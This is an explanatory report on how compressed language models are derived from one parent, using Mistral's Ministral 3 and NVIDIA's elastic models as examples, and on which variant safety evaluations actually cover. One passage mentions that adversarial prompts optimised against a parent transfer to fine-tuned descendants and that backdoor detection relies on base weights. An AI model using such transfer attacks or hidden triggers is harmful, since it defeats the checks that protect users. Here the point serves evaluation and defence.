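# Identifying and Governing Compressed AI Models Derived from One Parent

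## Parents, variants and releases

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of writing to produce text a fragment at a time. Training one is expensive, but a developer who has done it can derive cheaper models from the result. The usual methods are cutting parts out of the trained model, storing its numbers less precisely, and training a smaller model to copy its outputs. Engineers call all of these methods compression. The original model is the parent model, each model derived from it is a variant, and the parent and all its variants form a family.

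Developers compress models mostly for practical reasons. A compressed model can run on a laptop or a phone, and a company with millions of users needs fewer chips to serve it. But laws, safety reports and contracts usually refer to "the model" in the singular, and after compression that could mean the parent or any of its variants.

### What a model consists of

A language model consists mostly of a long list of numbers called weights, or parameters (the terms are used interchangeably here), so a "24-billion-parameter model" has 24 billion weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the release of advanced models, describes them as defining a model's behaviour by adjusting how it prioritises different parts of its input. The program turns a user's text into numbers, combines them with the weights in one layer after another, and calculates a probability for every token (a word or piece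 of a word) that might come next.

The weights begin as random numbers. Training on billions or trillions of tokens of text adjusts them so that the model predicts the text better. A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the weights at some moment. Developers save many checkpoints during training, and the file they finally publish is also a checkpoint, so in technical papers the word often means "this particular set of weights".

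Before users interact with a checkpoint, the developer normally adds standing instructions, settings that control how randomly each word is chosen, and perhaps filters that block certain requests. A model version is one specific set of weights together with its configuration and safeguards, so two services can run identical weights and still offer different model versions.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that went into training, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A common estimate is

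training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six has a simple origin. To make a prediction, the model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token, and working out how to correct the weights afterwards costs about twice as much again. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, applies this rule to several public models. Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba, took in 36 trillion tokens, which gives about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, with 1 billion parameters and 9 trillion tokens, comes to 5.4 × 10^22, about a thirtieth as much. The rule suits models that start from random weights. If a variant starts from a parent's finished weights, the formula gives only the cost of the additional training, and whoever uses it must decide separately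 what to do about the parent's share.

### Pruning, quantisation and distillation

Pruning removes weights, layers or dimensions from a trained model. Some methods set individual weights to zero and keep the model's shape. Others remove whole layers or make every layer narrower, which reduces the number of parameters.

Quantisation stores a model's weights, and sometimes the intermediate values it computes, in fewer bits. Developers commonly publish weights at 16 bits each. Four bits can represent only sixteen different values, so nearly every weight in a 4-bit copy is a rounded version of the original.

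Distillation trains a student model to reproduce the outputs of a teacher model. The student may learn from the teacher's full set of probabilities for each next token, or only from text the teacher generated. Training only on generated text does not require having the teacher's weights.

Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, sort changes to a model by whether they can affect what it does. A new file format, different chips or a faster way of doing the same calculation cannot, as long as the results stay identical. Pruning, quantisation and distillation can, and Pacchiardi and colleagues expect pruning and quantisation to worsen performance in most cases. Quantisation changes how a model's numbers are stored in memory, but it discards information by rounding them, whereas a new file format leaves them unchanged.

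### What a variant inherits

Two models have weight ancestry when someone computed the weights of one from the weights of the other. Quantised copies have it, as do pruned copies, which keep only some of the parent's weights. So do fine-tuned models, which a developer has trained further on additional examples, usually to suit them to a task. A student model that starts from random weights does not have weight ancestry with its teacher. It may learn to answer much as the teacher does, but none of its weights derive from the teacher's.

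Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, measured this distinction by training small language models of about 30 million parameters, deriving others from them, and comparing pairs using a score computed from the weights alone. The score is close to 1 for related models and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Quantised copies averaged 0.999 against their parents and pruned copies 0.937, while distilled students averaged 0.002 and unrelated models 0.003. By this measure, a student is no closer to its teacher than an unrelated model is, although distillation raised the agreement between their next-token predictions by 1.4 percentage points. They conclude that "behavioral similarity does not imply weight ancestry". The comparison included only three distilled students, and commercial models are hundreds or thousands of times larger, so the exact values are only a rough guide. The conclusion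 hardly depends on them, because a distilled student learns from its teacher's outputs rather than inheriting its weights.

Weight ancestry does not guarantee similar behaviour either. Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B-Depth is a public model made by removing half the layers of a Llama model and training the remainder on about 94 billion tokens, with the uncut model as teacher. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) reports that it solved 23.9% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, which is 49.2% of the original's score. It kept 34.3% of the original's score on MBPP+, a set of short programming tasks. The paper cautions that this is not a clean experiment, because the model differs from the paper's own test models in training data and several other respects, and it needed some extra fine-tuning before the test. Even so, the model achieved less than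 half of its parent's score on both tests, despite inheriting its parent's weights and being trained with the parent as teacher.

A model pruned and then distilled from its parent inherits from it in both ways. The running example below is a family of such models. *Ministral 3* (2026), a technical report from the French developer Mistral AI, describes nine downloadable models with 3, 8 or 14 billion parameters, all descended from the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small 3.1. Mistral pruned the parent in stages and after each stage trained the smaller model to match the parent's output probabilities.

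The two inheritances can also come from different models. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese developer DeepSeek made its smaller "distilled" models by fine-tuning existing Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples. One of them, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, started from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) compared these two models and found that its coarse measure of shared descent stayed at 0.999 or above, though a finer measure showed that the weights had changed. The word "distilled" in a model's name therefore doesn't show whether the model inherited weights from another, since Thakur and Khoury's students inherited none.

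| Model | Where its weights started | Its teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Quantised copy | The parent's weights, rounded | None |
| Pruned copy | The parent's weights, cut down | None |
| Student trained from scratch | Random numbers | The parent |
| Ministral 3 base models | The parent's weights, cut down | The parent |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DeepSeek-R1 |

### Downloads and services

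Release means making a model version available to people outside the developer, which can be done in two main ways. The developer can publish the weights for download, which makes the model "open-weight". In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) prefer this term to "open source" for most such models, because the developers withhold the training data and code. The developer can also keep the weights and offer an API, an interface through which users send requests to a model that runs on someone else's machines. An API "exposes behavior but not weights" (*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

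A developer has more control over a closed model than an open one. As Tse and colleagues point out, a developer can open a closed model at any time but can never reverse that decision, because copies will already exist elsewhere. An API provider can monitor use, though it sees rather little of what its customers build, and can fix a fault for everyone at once. The publisher of a downloadable model can only offer a corrected version and hope people adopt it.

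People other than the original developer, called downstream modifiers, can also download a model, alter it and so add to its family. *QLoRA Fine-Tuning of Ministral LLM for Sequence-to-Function Protein Annotation* (2026) describes loading the smallest Ministral 3 base model in 4-bit precision and training it to annotate proteins. At 4 bits the model takes up less than 3 gigabytes of memory, whereas 3 billion weights at 16 bits would need about 6. The result is a quantised copy of a pruned and distilled variant, and it is not one of the nine models that Mistral released.

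An outsider's knowledge of a model also depends on how they access it. Anyone who has downloaded a model can inspect its weights, but the weights come with no reliable account of their history. Model-sharing platforms have an optional field for naming a model's parent, but *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) notes that the platforms have no mechanism to verify the entry. An API user sees only the outputs and the name the provider has chosen for the service, and the provider can replace the weights without changing that name.

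### Which of them is "the model"?

Suppose a developer trains a model of 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the rule above. Its safety staff test this parent at length, including on whether it will help write malicious software, and publish the results under the product's name. At 16 bits per weight the model fills 140 gigabytes, so it is expensive to serve. The engineers therefore remove layers until 50 billion parameters remain, round those to four bits, and put the resulting 25-gigabyte copy behind the API under the same name, so all customer requests go to the copy and none to the parent.

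The safety evaluation now describes weights that nobody outside the company uses. This can cause problems even if nobody lies. Nobody has tested the served copy, so nobody knows whether it is less capable than the parent and therefore less dangerous, or whether compression has made it less likely to refuse harmful requests. If the developer has a duty to report on the models it releases, it has results only for the parent, even though it released the copy. Whether the copy meets a compute threshold depends on whether a variant inherits its parent's compute. The parent's training took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, but the copy saw no further training tokens, so the same formula adds nothing for it. And when a customer reports a harmful answer, an investigator who loads the parent may fail to reproduce it and close the case.

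The obvious remedy is to test what one serves, and for a single copy it would be hard to defend doing less. Testing becomes expensive when the family has nine members, each of which may circulate at several levels of precision and receive updates, and some of which belong to people the developer has never met. Results from the parent are also of some use. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* cites a finding by Tan and colleagues (2025) that adversarial prompts (inputs built to make a model misbehave) work better on a fine-tuned model when they were optimised against its pretrained parent than when they were optimised against an unrelated model. It also cites a method for detecting backdoors (hidden triggers planted in a model) that relies on the base model's weights and works less well without them. Both results concern fine-tuned models, and they may not hold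 to the same degree after heavy pruning. They still give an evaluator reason to want to know a variant's parent and to have a way of telling the two apart.

Measurement alone cannot settle how different a variant must be before it counts as another model. In a study by outside experts, published by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Pacchiardi and colleagues hold that there is no "objective and meaningful choice" of the point at which an altered model becomes a distinct one. They propose ways to measure the change in behaviour and leave the threshold to policymakers, since a provider's duties under European law can depend on it. The answer may reasonably vary with the purpose. Someone adding up training compute could treat the 4-bit copy and its parent as one model, while someone checking whether the service refuses dangerous requests would be wise to treat them as two.

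## How one parent becomes a family of models

Mistral made Ministral 3 by alternating pruning and distillation, a procedure it calls Cascade Distillation. A freshly pruned model performs badly because its remaining weights were trained to work with the ones that were removed. Distillation repairs the damage, and the engineers can then prune the model again.

### Cascade Distillation

According to *Ministral 3*, Mistral first prunes the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small 3.1 to 14 billion parameters. It then trains the pruned model on text and images, in sequences of up to 16,384 tokens, with the parent as teacher. Mistral trains one copy of this short-context model further, on sequences of up to 262,144 tokens, and releases it as Ministral 3 14B Base. It prunes another copy to 8 billion parameters and repeats the process, then uses the short-context 8B model as the source of the 3B model's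 starting weights.

Ministral 3 8B Base therefore descends from the same short-context checkpoint as Ministral 3 14B Base, not from the 14B model itself. That checkpoint is not among the nine releases, so anyone drawing the family tree from the public downloads alone would miss it.

Each smaller model starts with weights from the next larger one, but they all train with the same teacher, the 24-billion-parameter parent. Even the 3B model does, though the parent is eight times its size. Mistral also tried a stronger teacher, Mistral Medium 3, for this stage of the 14B model's training and got a weaker student.

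The Korean telecoms company KT ran a similar cascade with a different choice of teachers. According to KT's *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026), the company pruned an 11.5-billion-parameter model to about 5 billion, distilled it, and pruned it again to 2.3 billion. It trained the smallest model with the intermediate model as teacher and then the largest, reasoning that a small student often learns poorly from a much larger teacher. KT also tested the general recipe on a 1.8-billion-parameter stand-in. The pruned and distilled version scored 42.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing would score about 25%. A version trained from scratch with about four and a half times as much computation scored 26.9%.

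Derivation can also make a model larger. KT built its 11.5-billion-parameter model from an 8-billion-parameter one by duplicating some layers, which raised the layer count from 32 to 48, and then training the enlarged model further.

### Choosing what to prune

A language model represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers that every layer modifies. The length of this list is the hidden dimension. Each layer also contains a feed-forward block, which expands the vector into a longer list, whose length is the feed-forward dimension, and then reduces it to its original length. Mistral can shrink the number of layers, the hidden dimension and the feed-forward dimension.

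| Model | Pruned from | Layers | Hidden dimension | Feed-forward dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | Mistral Small 3.1 | 40 | 5,120 | 16,384 |
| Ministral 3 8B | Short-context 14B model | 34 | 4,096 | 14,336 |
| Ministral 3 3B | Short-context 8B model | 26 | 3,072 | 9,216 |

To decide what to remove, Mistral runs a large batch of sample data through the model and records the intermediate values, called activations.

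It begins with whole layers. For each layer it divides the norm of the outgoing vector (its length in the geometric sense) by the norm of the incoming one, and averages the ratio over the batch:

layer score = average of ‖output‖ / ‖input‖

The layers with the highest scores are kept. If a vector of length 10 enters each of two layers and leaves one with length 10.2 and the other with length 13, the second layer appears to do more and is more likely to be kept. (*Ministral 3* describes the score in its text as the ratio of input to output, which would reverse the ranking, but its pseudocode divides output by input.) The score takes little compute because it needs no trial removals, and Mistral found it a good guide. However, it doesn't capture the effect of a layer that changes a vector's direction without lengthening it.

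*Nemotron Elastic* (Taghibakhshi, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2025), from NVIDIA, uses a slower method. It removes layers one at a time and measures how far the model's final outputs move, which captures changes in direction as well as length.

Mistral shrinks the hidden dimension with principal component analysis, a standard statistical method that finds the directions along which data varies most. If two numbers in the vector nearly always rise and fall together, one combined number can carry almost all the information in both. Mistral pools activations from every layer, computes a single rotation of the vector from them, and keeps only the leading directions, which means 4,096 out of 5,120 when going from the 14B model to the 8B. The whole network has to share one rotation because the same vector runs through all of it. Each new weight touching the hidden dimension is a blend of several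 old weights, so deleting rows and columns from the larger model's weight matrices would not reproduce the smaller model's.

The feed-forward block computes

W₂ (SiLU(W₁x) ⊙ W₃x)

where x is the incoming vector, W₁, W₂ and W₃ are tables of weights, and ⊙ multiplies two lists number by number. SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones towards zero. The part in the outer brackets is the long list of intermediate values. Mistral averages the absolute size of each value over the batch, keeps those with the highest averages, and deletes the weights that served the rest. An intermediate value that is nearly always close to zero usually contributes little to the output, although the score takes no account of how strongly W₂ would amplify it.

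Most of the reduction in size comes from the feed-forward blocks. Each block has 3 × hidden dimension × feed-forward dimension weights. Across all layers, that comes to about 10.1 billion weights in the 14B model, 6.0 billion in the 8B and 2.2 billion in the 3B. Moderate cuts to the hidden dimension, the feed-forward dimension and the number of layers produce a much smaller model because their effects multiply.

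Mistral leaves some parts of the design unchanged. All three sizes have the same number of attention heads, the components that combine information from different tokens, and the same vocabulary of about 131,000 tokens. They also share a 410-million-parameter vision encoder, which processes images. Mistral copied this encoder from the parent and kept it frozen. Only the layer connecting the encoder to the language model is new in each size.

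### Training against the parent's probabilities

In ordinary training, a model's score at each step depends only on the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The teacher's full set of probabilities also carries information about the alternatives. Mistral measures the gap between the two models with the forward Kullback-Leibler divergence, or forward KL:

D(P‖S) = Σ P(v) × ln( P(v) / S(v) )

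Here P(v) is the parent's probability for token v, S(v) is the student's, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. Suppose there are three possible next tokens, to which the parent gives probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the student 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Then

0.7 × ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.085

The result is zero when the two match exactly, and training adjusts the student's weights to reduce it. "Forward" means that the parent's probabilities weight the terms, so the result increases when the student gives very little probability to any token that has a meaningful probability under the parent. If the student had given the middle token a probability of 0.01, that term alone would have been about 0.6.

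Many developers mix this objective with ordinary next-token training. Mistral tried various mixtures but got better results from forward KL alone, so during this stage it trains the student only to match the parent's output.

The student's performance depends on which version of the parent is used as the teacher. In a test on the 3B model, Mistral compared the base version of Mistral Small 3.1 with versions trained to follow instructions or to reason as teachers. The instruction-following teacher produced a student that was better at mathematics and code and about equal in general knowledge.

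### Three sizes, nine releases

The cascade produces three base models of different sizes, which continue a text but have not been trained as assistants. Mistral then makes an instruct model and a reasoning model from each base model, for a total of nine releases. These may or may not count as nine separate models in law.

To make the instruct models, Mistral fine-tunes the base model on example conversations while distilling from Mistral Medium 3. This stronger teacher had made pretraining worse, but it helps at this stage. The model then generates pairs of answers to the same prompts, a separate reward model picks the better answer in each pair, and further training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely.

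The reasoning models also start from the base models, so they are siblings of the instruct models rather than descendants. Mistral fine-tunes them on worked chains of reasoning, then applies reinforcement learning that rewards correct solutions to problems in mathematics, code and visual reasoning. A further round of reinforcement learning covers open-ended tasks, with another model grading each answer against a list of criteria. The last step, as with the instruct models, is training on preferred answers.

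The recipe worked less well for the 3B model, which became long-winded and sometimes repeated itself endlessly after plain fine-tuning on reasoning examples. Mistral fixed this by distilling from another model, Magistral Small 1.2. Several of the nine models therefore had teachers other than Mistral Small 3.1, and a lineage record listing only that parent would omit them.

### Rounding the weights

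Quantisation leaves the layers and dimensions as they are. In its simplest form, the engineer picks a scale s, divides each weight w by it, and rounds to the nearest whole number:

q = round(w / s)  and  ŵ = s × q

The file stores the small integer q, and the software multiplies it by s to recover an approximate weight ŵ. For a weight of 0.137 and a scale of 0.05, the division gives 2.74, which rounds to 3, and 3 × 0.05 is 0.15. The model now computes with 0.15 instead of 0.137, an error of 0.013. The error is at most half the scale, 0.025 here, as long as the weight falls within the range the integers cover. Four-bit integers commonly run from −8 to 7, so at this scale any weight above 0.35 becomes 0.35.

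A scale large enough to fit the largest weight in a group can round small weights to zero. For example, a weight of 3.5 needs a scale of 0.5, which rounds a weight of 0.137 to zero. Engineers therefore give each small block of weights its own scale, so that an outlier reduces precision only within its block. Many current formats also space their levels unevenly, with finer steps near zero. NVIDIA's 4-bit format, NVFP4, does both.

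Post-training quantisation applies this rounding to a finished model without further training. In *Star Elastic*, Taghibakhshi, Cai and colleagues (2026) applied it to a reasoning model of 30 billion parameters. Rounding to 8 bits kept 98.7% of the average benchmark score. Rounding to NVFP4, a 4-bit format, lowered average accuracy by 4.12%, so they added quantisation-aware distillation, which trains the rounded model against the original's outputs so that its weights adapt to the coarse levels. After about 5 billion tokens of this training, the 4-bit model kept 97.8% of the original's score. It took up 18.7 gigabytes of memory instead of 58.9, with its attention layers and some neighbouring layers kept at 16 bits.

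A developer can also use low precision during training just to reduce the computation needed. Mistral fine-tuned its instruct models "with fp8 quantization", meaning 8-bit numbers. Developers who do this often keep a more precise copy of the weights for updates, and they can publish the model at either precision. A model described as trained in 8 bits may therefore have more than 8 bits per weight when downloaded.

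### Putting the teacher's layers back

The methods described so far require a separate training run for each new model size. *Boomerang Distillation Enables Zero-Shot Model Size Interpolation* (Kangaslahti, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) describes how to create models of sizes between a student and its teacher without additional training.

Imagine a teacher with eight layers, grouped in pairs. The student starts with four layers, copied from the first layer of each pair. Kangaslahti and colleagues then train it with a combination of ordinary next-token training, the KL divergence and a third term, which compares the vector leaving each student layer with the vector leaving the matching pair in the teacher. The third term is

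1 − (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

where a and b are the two vectors. It equals zero when they point in the same direction. Each student layer thus learns to do approximately the work of two teacher layers, which makes them interchangeable. Replacing the student's last layer with the teacher's last pair gives a five-layer model, replacing the next one gives six layers, and so on back up to the teacher.

In the main experiment the teacher was Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. Kangaslahti and colleagues made the student by removing about every other layer, which left 2.7 billion parameters, and trained it on 2.1 billion tokens. The hybrids improved steadily with size. They performed about as well as models of the same sizes that had each been distilled separately, and the larger hybrids did better. Kangaslahti and colleagues suspect that their training text was worse than Alibaba's,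 so retraining damaged the original weights, many of which the hybrids kept intact. In a test on Pythia, an older model family trained on the same text that the experiment used, the separately distilled models did better, which supports this explanation.

The method depends on the student having started from the teacher's layers. When the student started from random weights, inserting teacher layers brought almost no improvement. With a student that started from the teacher's layers, the method worked to some extent even without the KL and alignment terms. It also worked when DistilBERT, a student published in 2019, was combined with its teacher BERT, although the two weren't built for this use.

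Layers cannot be moved between models with different hidden dimensions. A layer from Ministral 3 14B takes 5,120 numbers as input, so it does not fit into Ministral 3 8B, where layers take 4,096. If the hidden dimensions match, anyone who has downloaded a suitable student and its teacher can combine their layers into models that neither developer trained or tested. Kangaslahti and colleagues warn that these hybrids may inherit or amplify the teacher's biases, and recommend fully evaluating the hybrids before use and giving them additional safety training.

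### Several models in one file

A nested or "elastic" model contains smaller working models within its weights. *MatFormer* (2023), by researchers at Google DeepMind and three universities, describes a design that nests the feed-forward blocks. The smallest version uses the first eighth of each block's intermediate values, and the larger ones use the first quarter, the first half and all of them. Each training step updates the model at one of these four widths, chosen at random. The first eighth takes part in every step and the last half in only a quarter of them, so the most useful computations end up at the front.

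A user can then cut the model down to any of the four widths, or use different widths in different layers, which *MatFormer* calls Mix'n'Match. With g widths and l layers there are gˡ combinations, so four widths and 24 layers would give about 280 trillion. Nobody will ever run most of them, but those that change width only gradually between layers performed well in the tests, although training had never targeted them. The largest language model tested had only 850 million parameters.

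Google has since used the design in a commercial model, Gemma 3n, which it offers as E2B and E4B. Google's *Gemma 3n model overview* confirms that E4B contains the parameters of E2B, and Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, adds that Google trained the two together. Google also released a tool for making sizes in between. Google's *Introducing Gemma 3n* describes doing this by setting each layer's feed-forward dimension between 8,192 and 16,384 and skipping some layers. The E in the names stands for "effective", and the full parameter counts are higher than the names suggest. The Decoder's *Google launches Gemma 3n* gives them as 5 billion for E2B and 8 billion for E4B.

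NVIDIA's *Nemotron Elastic* starts from an already trained reasoning model with 12 billion parameters. Taghibakhshi and colleagues ranked the model's components by importance and reordered them, with the most important first. They added a small network, the router, which takes a target size and selects how much of each component to keep. They trained the router and the model together on 110 billion tokens, switching between target sizes, with a frozen copy of the original model as teacher. The resulting file contains models of 12, 9 and 6 billion parameters. Extracting a smaller model requires deleting the weights it does not use, but no further training.

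*Star Elastic* extends the method to the 30-billion-parameter model from the rounding experiment, nesting models of 23 and 12 billion parameters inside it. One file of 58.9 gigabytes holds all three, while separate files would take about 126 gigabytes. When all three models received equal training time on long texts, the largest got worse as the smaller ones improved, so Taghibakhshi, Cai and colleagues gave it half of the training steps in that phase.

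The largest member of an elastic family is a different model from the parent, because its weights were trained on another 160 billion tokens. The two could easily be mistaken for each other, since both have 30 billion parameters, their names are similar, and they score nearly the same on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions (72.1% for the largest member and 73.1% for the parent).

Two members of an elastic model family can also produce one answer together. Reasoning models write out a long chain of working before they reply, and Taghibakhshi, Cai and colleagues let one member do the working and another write the reply. Over a wide range of time limits, the best arrangement used the 23-billion-parameter model for the working and the full model for the reply. Compared with the usual way of limiting a single model's thinking, switching between members raised accuracy by up to 16%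 and cut delay by a factor of up to 1.9. If a service that works this way gives a harmful answer, there may be no single model that produced it.

### Deriving a model for each device

In all these methods, a person still chooses the target sizes. *AutoCompress* (Liang, Taghibakhshi and colleagues, 2026), by many of the same NVIDIA researchers, automates that choice. It starts from the observation that parameter count is a poor predictor of the resources a model needs to run. The researchers compared two designs with the same 3.61 billion parameters on one graphics card, and the narrower, deeper one took 35% longer to respond.

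AutoCompress takes as input a parent model and a description of its intended use: the hardware, the typical length of requests and replies, and limits on memory, delay or throughput. It first measures how long different kinds of layer take on the actual device, with the actual serving software, and adds up these times to predict the speed of any candidate design. It then reorders the parent's weights by importance, as in the elastic models, and trains a router to choose a design. The router's objective is

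L = L_KD + α Σ [ max(0, ρ − 1) + max(0, 0.98 − ρ) ]

L_KD is the forward KL divergence from the parent. For each limited resource, ρ is the predicted use divided by the limit, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when a design uses 98% to 100% of the limit and grows outside that range, which discourages designs that exceed a limit or leave capacity unused. Finally, the software extracts the chosen design from the parent's weights and repairs it by distillation.

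The search can give every layer a different shape, which allows about 10⁵² possible designs for one of the parents. Liang and colleagues tested the search on three uses and compared the results with an adapted version of Minitron, an earlier NVIDIA pruning method that gives all layers the same shape.

| Intended use | Hardware | Main limits | AutoCompress average | Adapted Minitron average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
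| Character in a video game | RTX 5070 | 750 ms, 4 GiB | 26.7% | 20.1% |
| Coding assistant on a home computer | RTX 5080 | 11.5 s, 13.96 GiB | 68.9% | 66.6% |
| Data centre | 8 × H100 | 50% more throughput than the parent | 67.9% | 67.3% |

The averages cover eight benchmarks. The advantage is clear under the tightest limits and slight in the data centre. The team built the comparison method itself, so an outside test would be useful. The coding and data-centre models come from the same parent and have similar averages, but their internal shapes differ because they run on different hardware.

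The game-character model has the longest ancestry. Its parent is the 12-billion-parameter member of the *Star Elastic* family, so its weights had already been through elastic training and extraction before AutoCompress pruned and distilled them again. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for secondary-school students, Taghibakhshi, Cai and colleagues report 78.5% for the 12-billion-parameter model, while its descendant scored 0.4%. Differences in test settings could hardly explain a gap that large, though the loss may not matter for a model that plays a game character.

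Liang and colleagues also applied the method to Nemotron 3.5 Super, a 120-billion-parameter model that needs about 280 gigabytes of memory to run with long inputs. They compressed it to fit on one B200, a data-centre chip with 180 gigabytes. The resulting model has 74 billion parameters, uses 178 gigabytes and keeps about 95% of the parent's average score. They judged that running the comparison method would take too much compute at this scale, so the experiment shows that the automated search can handle a large model, but not that it beats a simpler search. The search and retraining took about 64 hours on 128 chips.

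## How far a variant behaves like its parent

A compressed model that keeps 95% of its parent's average score may do most tasks as well as the parent and a few much worse. The average also leaves out any behaviour that the benchmarks don't test, such as refusing to help with dangerous requests.

### Uneven losses in the Ministral 3 family

*Ministral 3* compares the three base models with their 24-billion-parameter parent on 15 measures. Seven of them show the range:

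| Benchmark | Subject | Parent (24B) | 14B | 8B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | School science | 91.6 | 89.9 | 88.0 | 85.5 |
| MMLU | General knowledge | 81.0 | 79.4 | 76.1 | 70.7 |
| TriviaQA | Factual questions | 79.3 | 74.9 | 68.1 | 59.2 |
| MBPP | Short programs | 71.6 | 71.6 | 70.0 | 63.0 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 55.8 | 67.6 | 62.6 | 60.1 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 36.9 | 39.9 | 39.9 | 33.8 |
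| MathVista | Mathematics with images | 51.3 | 43.6 | 35.7 | 23.3 |

The 3B model keeps 93% of the parent's score on ARC-Challenge and 87% on MMLU, but 75% on TriviaQA and only 45% on MathVista. Test format probably explains part of the gap between MMLU and TriviaQA. MMLU offers four answers, so a model that has only partly retained a fact can often pick the right one, whereas TriviaQA requires the model to produce the answer.

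The large drop on MathVista must come from the connecting layer, which is new in each variant, or from the smaller language model, because the vision encoder is shared. The 3B model has not lost the general ability to use images, since it did much better on MMMU, another set of questions with images, where it scored 52.4 against the parent's 59.1.

All three variants beat their parent on MATH, with the 14B model ahead by 11.8 points. The gain must come from the training after pruning, which used between 1 and 3 trillion tokens. The choice of teacher may also have helped, since it affected mathematics performance in Mistral's own comparison. Among the variants, MATH scores fall from 67.6 to 60.1 as the models get smaller.

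Mistral ran these tests itself, and none of the benchmarks it lists measures whether a model refuses harmful requests.

### Predicting the loss from the parent

If a developer could calculate a variant's capability losses from facts about the parent, it would not need to test every variant. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to find formulas for this in *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression*. They studied pruning, quantisation and distillation, and treated mathematics, code and question answering separately.

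The measure was loss rather than accuracy. For a problem with a known solution, the loss is the average of −ln(p) over the solution's tokens, in nats, where p is the probability the model gives each token. An increase of 0.1 nats means the model gives the correct tokens roughly 10% less probability, and 1 nat means roughly 63% less. Each capability had 64 test problems.

Cheng and colleagues first compressed public models with 0.27 to 32 billion parameters. They pruned by replacing the weights closest to zero with zero, and quantised by plain rounding, without retraining in either case. The table gives the increase in loss on mathematics for some of the models.

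| Model | 30% of weights removed | Rounded to 4 bits | Rounded to 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-32B | +0.01 | +0.04 | +0.68 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.00 | +0.13 | +10.73 |
| Gemma-3-12B | +0.68 | +0.40 | +20.19 |
| Gemma-3-27B | +4.04 | +0.33 | +18.46 |
| Gemma-3-270M | +3.49 | +1.99 | +26.15 |

The same treatment left one model of about 30 billion parameters almost unharmed and ruined another. Larger models were not always more robust, since pruning damaged Gemma-3-27B far more than Gemma-3-12B. Rounding the weights to 8 or 6 bits changed the loss by no more than 0.01 nats in any model. At 3 bits most models became useless, but these figures come from coarse rounding that uses one scale for a whole row of weights. In tests on smaller models, giving each small group of weights its own scale reduced the damage at 3 bits.

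How weights are chosen for removal matters as much as how many are removed. Wanda, another pruning method, takes into account the usual size of each weight's inputs. When Cheng and colleagues removed 70% of Gemma-3-4B's weights, the loss on mathematics rose by 20.6 nats if they removed the smallest weights and by 2.1 nats if they used Wanda.

For mathematics and code, one formula described pruning fairly well:

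increase in loss = A × ((1 − d) / 0.3)^γ

Here d is the fraction of weights kept, and A is the increase in loss when 30% of the weights are removed. The formula estimates A from the parent's size, its number of training tokens and its loss before pruning. The exponent γ sets how steeply the loss rises as more weights are removed, and was 3.75 for mathematics and 3.05 for code. For a model in the middle of the fitted range, the formula predicts that loss on mathematics increases by 0.05 nats when 10% of the weights are removed, 0.7 at 20% and about 3.3 at 30%. A developer who has seen no harm from light pruning therefore has little reason to expect none after removing twice as many weights.

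Cheng and colleagues fitted the formula to Pythia models with 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters, saved at several stages of training. Because the curve has the same shape for each model, they needed only half the usual measurements. On four Pythia models left out of the fit, the average error was 0.073 nats for mathematics and 0.104 for code. A more flexible regression that used all the measurements had errors of 0.060 and 0.084. On OLMo-2, another model family, and with Wanda pruning, the formula did about as well as the regression.

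These later successes required new coefficients. With the coefficients from Pythia, predictions for OLMo-2 were off by 0.4 to 1.9 nats, compared with about 0.02 after refitting. Model size also caused problems. For a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, a prediction from its size and training was off by 0.23 nats on mathematics, while the median curve of the smaller models was off by only 0.05.

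Question-answering loss followed no common curve. Removing 30% of the weights of Qwen3-4B even lowered it by 0.79 nats. However, a change in loss is an imperfect guide to a change in behaviour. When Cheng and colleagues checked pruned copies of OLMo-3-32B whose question-answering loss had fallen, the copies did not give more correct answers.

The damage from quantisation stays small down to some number of bits and then jumps, at a point that depends on how many weights share a scale (the group size). A smooth formula did not fit this pattern, so Cheng and colleagues measured a grid of settings and interpolated between them. For group sizes they had not measured, interpolation gave an error of 0.065 nats on mathematics, compared with 0.333 for the best alternative. For a model outside the fit, the median of the models already tested was a better guide than interpolation on mathematics and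 question answering.

For distillation, they fine-tuned existing small models on worked answers from a commercial model. The main variable was the reuse ratio E, the number of training tokens divided by the number of distinct tokens available. For mathematics and code the predicted change is

change in loss = a × ln(1 + E)

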